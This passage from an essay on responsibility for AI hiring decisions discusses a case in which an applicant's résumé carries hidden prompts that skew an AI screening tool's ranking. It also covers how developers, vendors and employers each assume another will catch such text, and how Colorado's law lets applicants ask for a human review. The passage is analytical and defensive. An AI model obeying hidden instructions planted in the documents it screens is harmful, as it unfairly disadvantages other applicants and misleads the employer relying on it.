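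The problem of many hands arises when too many people contributed to an outcome, which makes it almost the opposite of a responsibility gap. Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, writing about government officials, and argued that individuals could still be held responsible for their own part in a collective decision. AI makes each person's part harder to identify. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the supply chain. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that a trained model combines many people's contributions into a single product.

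Hidden prompts can slip through when each company assumes another will catch them. The developer expects the vendor to clean the text, the vendor expects the employer to check the shortlist, and the employer expects the software to have removed any hidden prompts. Each assumption may sound reasonable to the company making it. The remedy is a written division of tasks that makes someone responsible for confirming that the others have done theirs. If the companies never agreed on one, they can all share responsibility for that failure.

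### Correcting the decision first

The deployer should correct the decision without waiting for responsibility to be divided, because the decision is made in its name and it has the power to change it. Even a careful employer should correct the ranking before arguing with the vendor about the cost.

Colorado's new law similarly separates correction from blame. If a screening tool materially influences a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role to the applicant within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for a human to review and reconsider the decision, without having to prove that the employer, the vendor or anyone else was at fault. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, look at the relevant primary evidence and not default to the tool's output.

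The right has serious limits. It applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which would probably let an employer refuse to reopen a job it has filled, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law also lets applicants correct inaccurate personal data, but that wouldn't help the rival, whose data was accurate, because the hidden prompt is in the injector's file. A reviewer who rereads only the rival's résumé could conclude that the software assessed it correctly and never discover why the rival came second. Reconsideration therefore has to include the files of the applicants who ranked higher, even if the employer can't show them to the rival.

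Correcting the result is more urgent than assigning blame. An employer that finds hidden text before making an offer can repeat the ranking for a few hundred dollars. A month after the hire, it may be able to offer an applicant who lost out only an apology and a future vacancy. The employer should therefore make no further offers until someone has redone the ranking.

The employer may hesitate to redo the ranking because the rival could use the corrected version as evidence. US federal courts don't allow later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. Legislators could extend that protection to an employer's decision to redo a ranking. The rival should still be able to see the corrected ranking, since it may be the only proof of who would have got the job.
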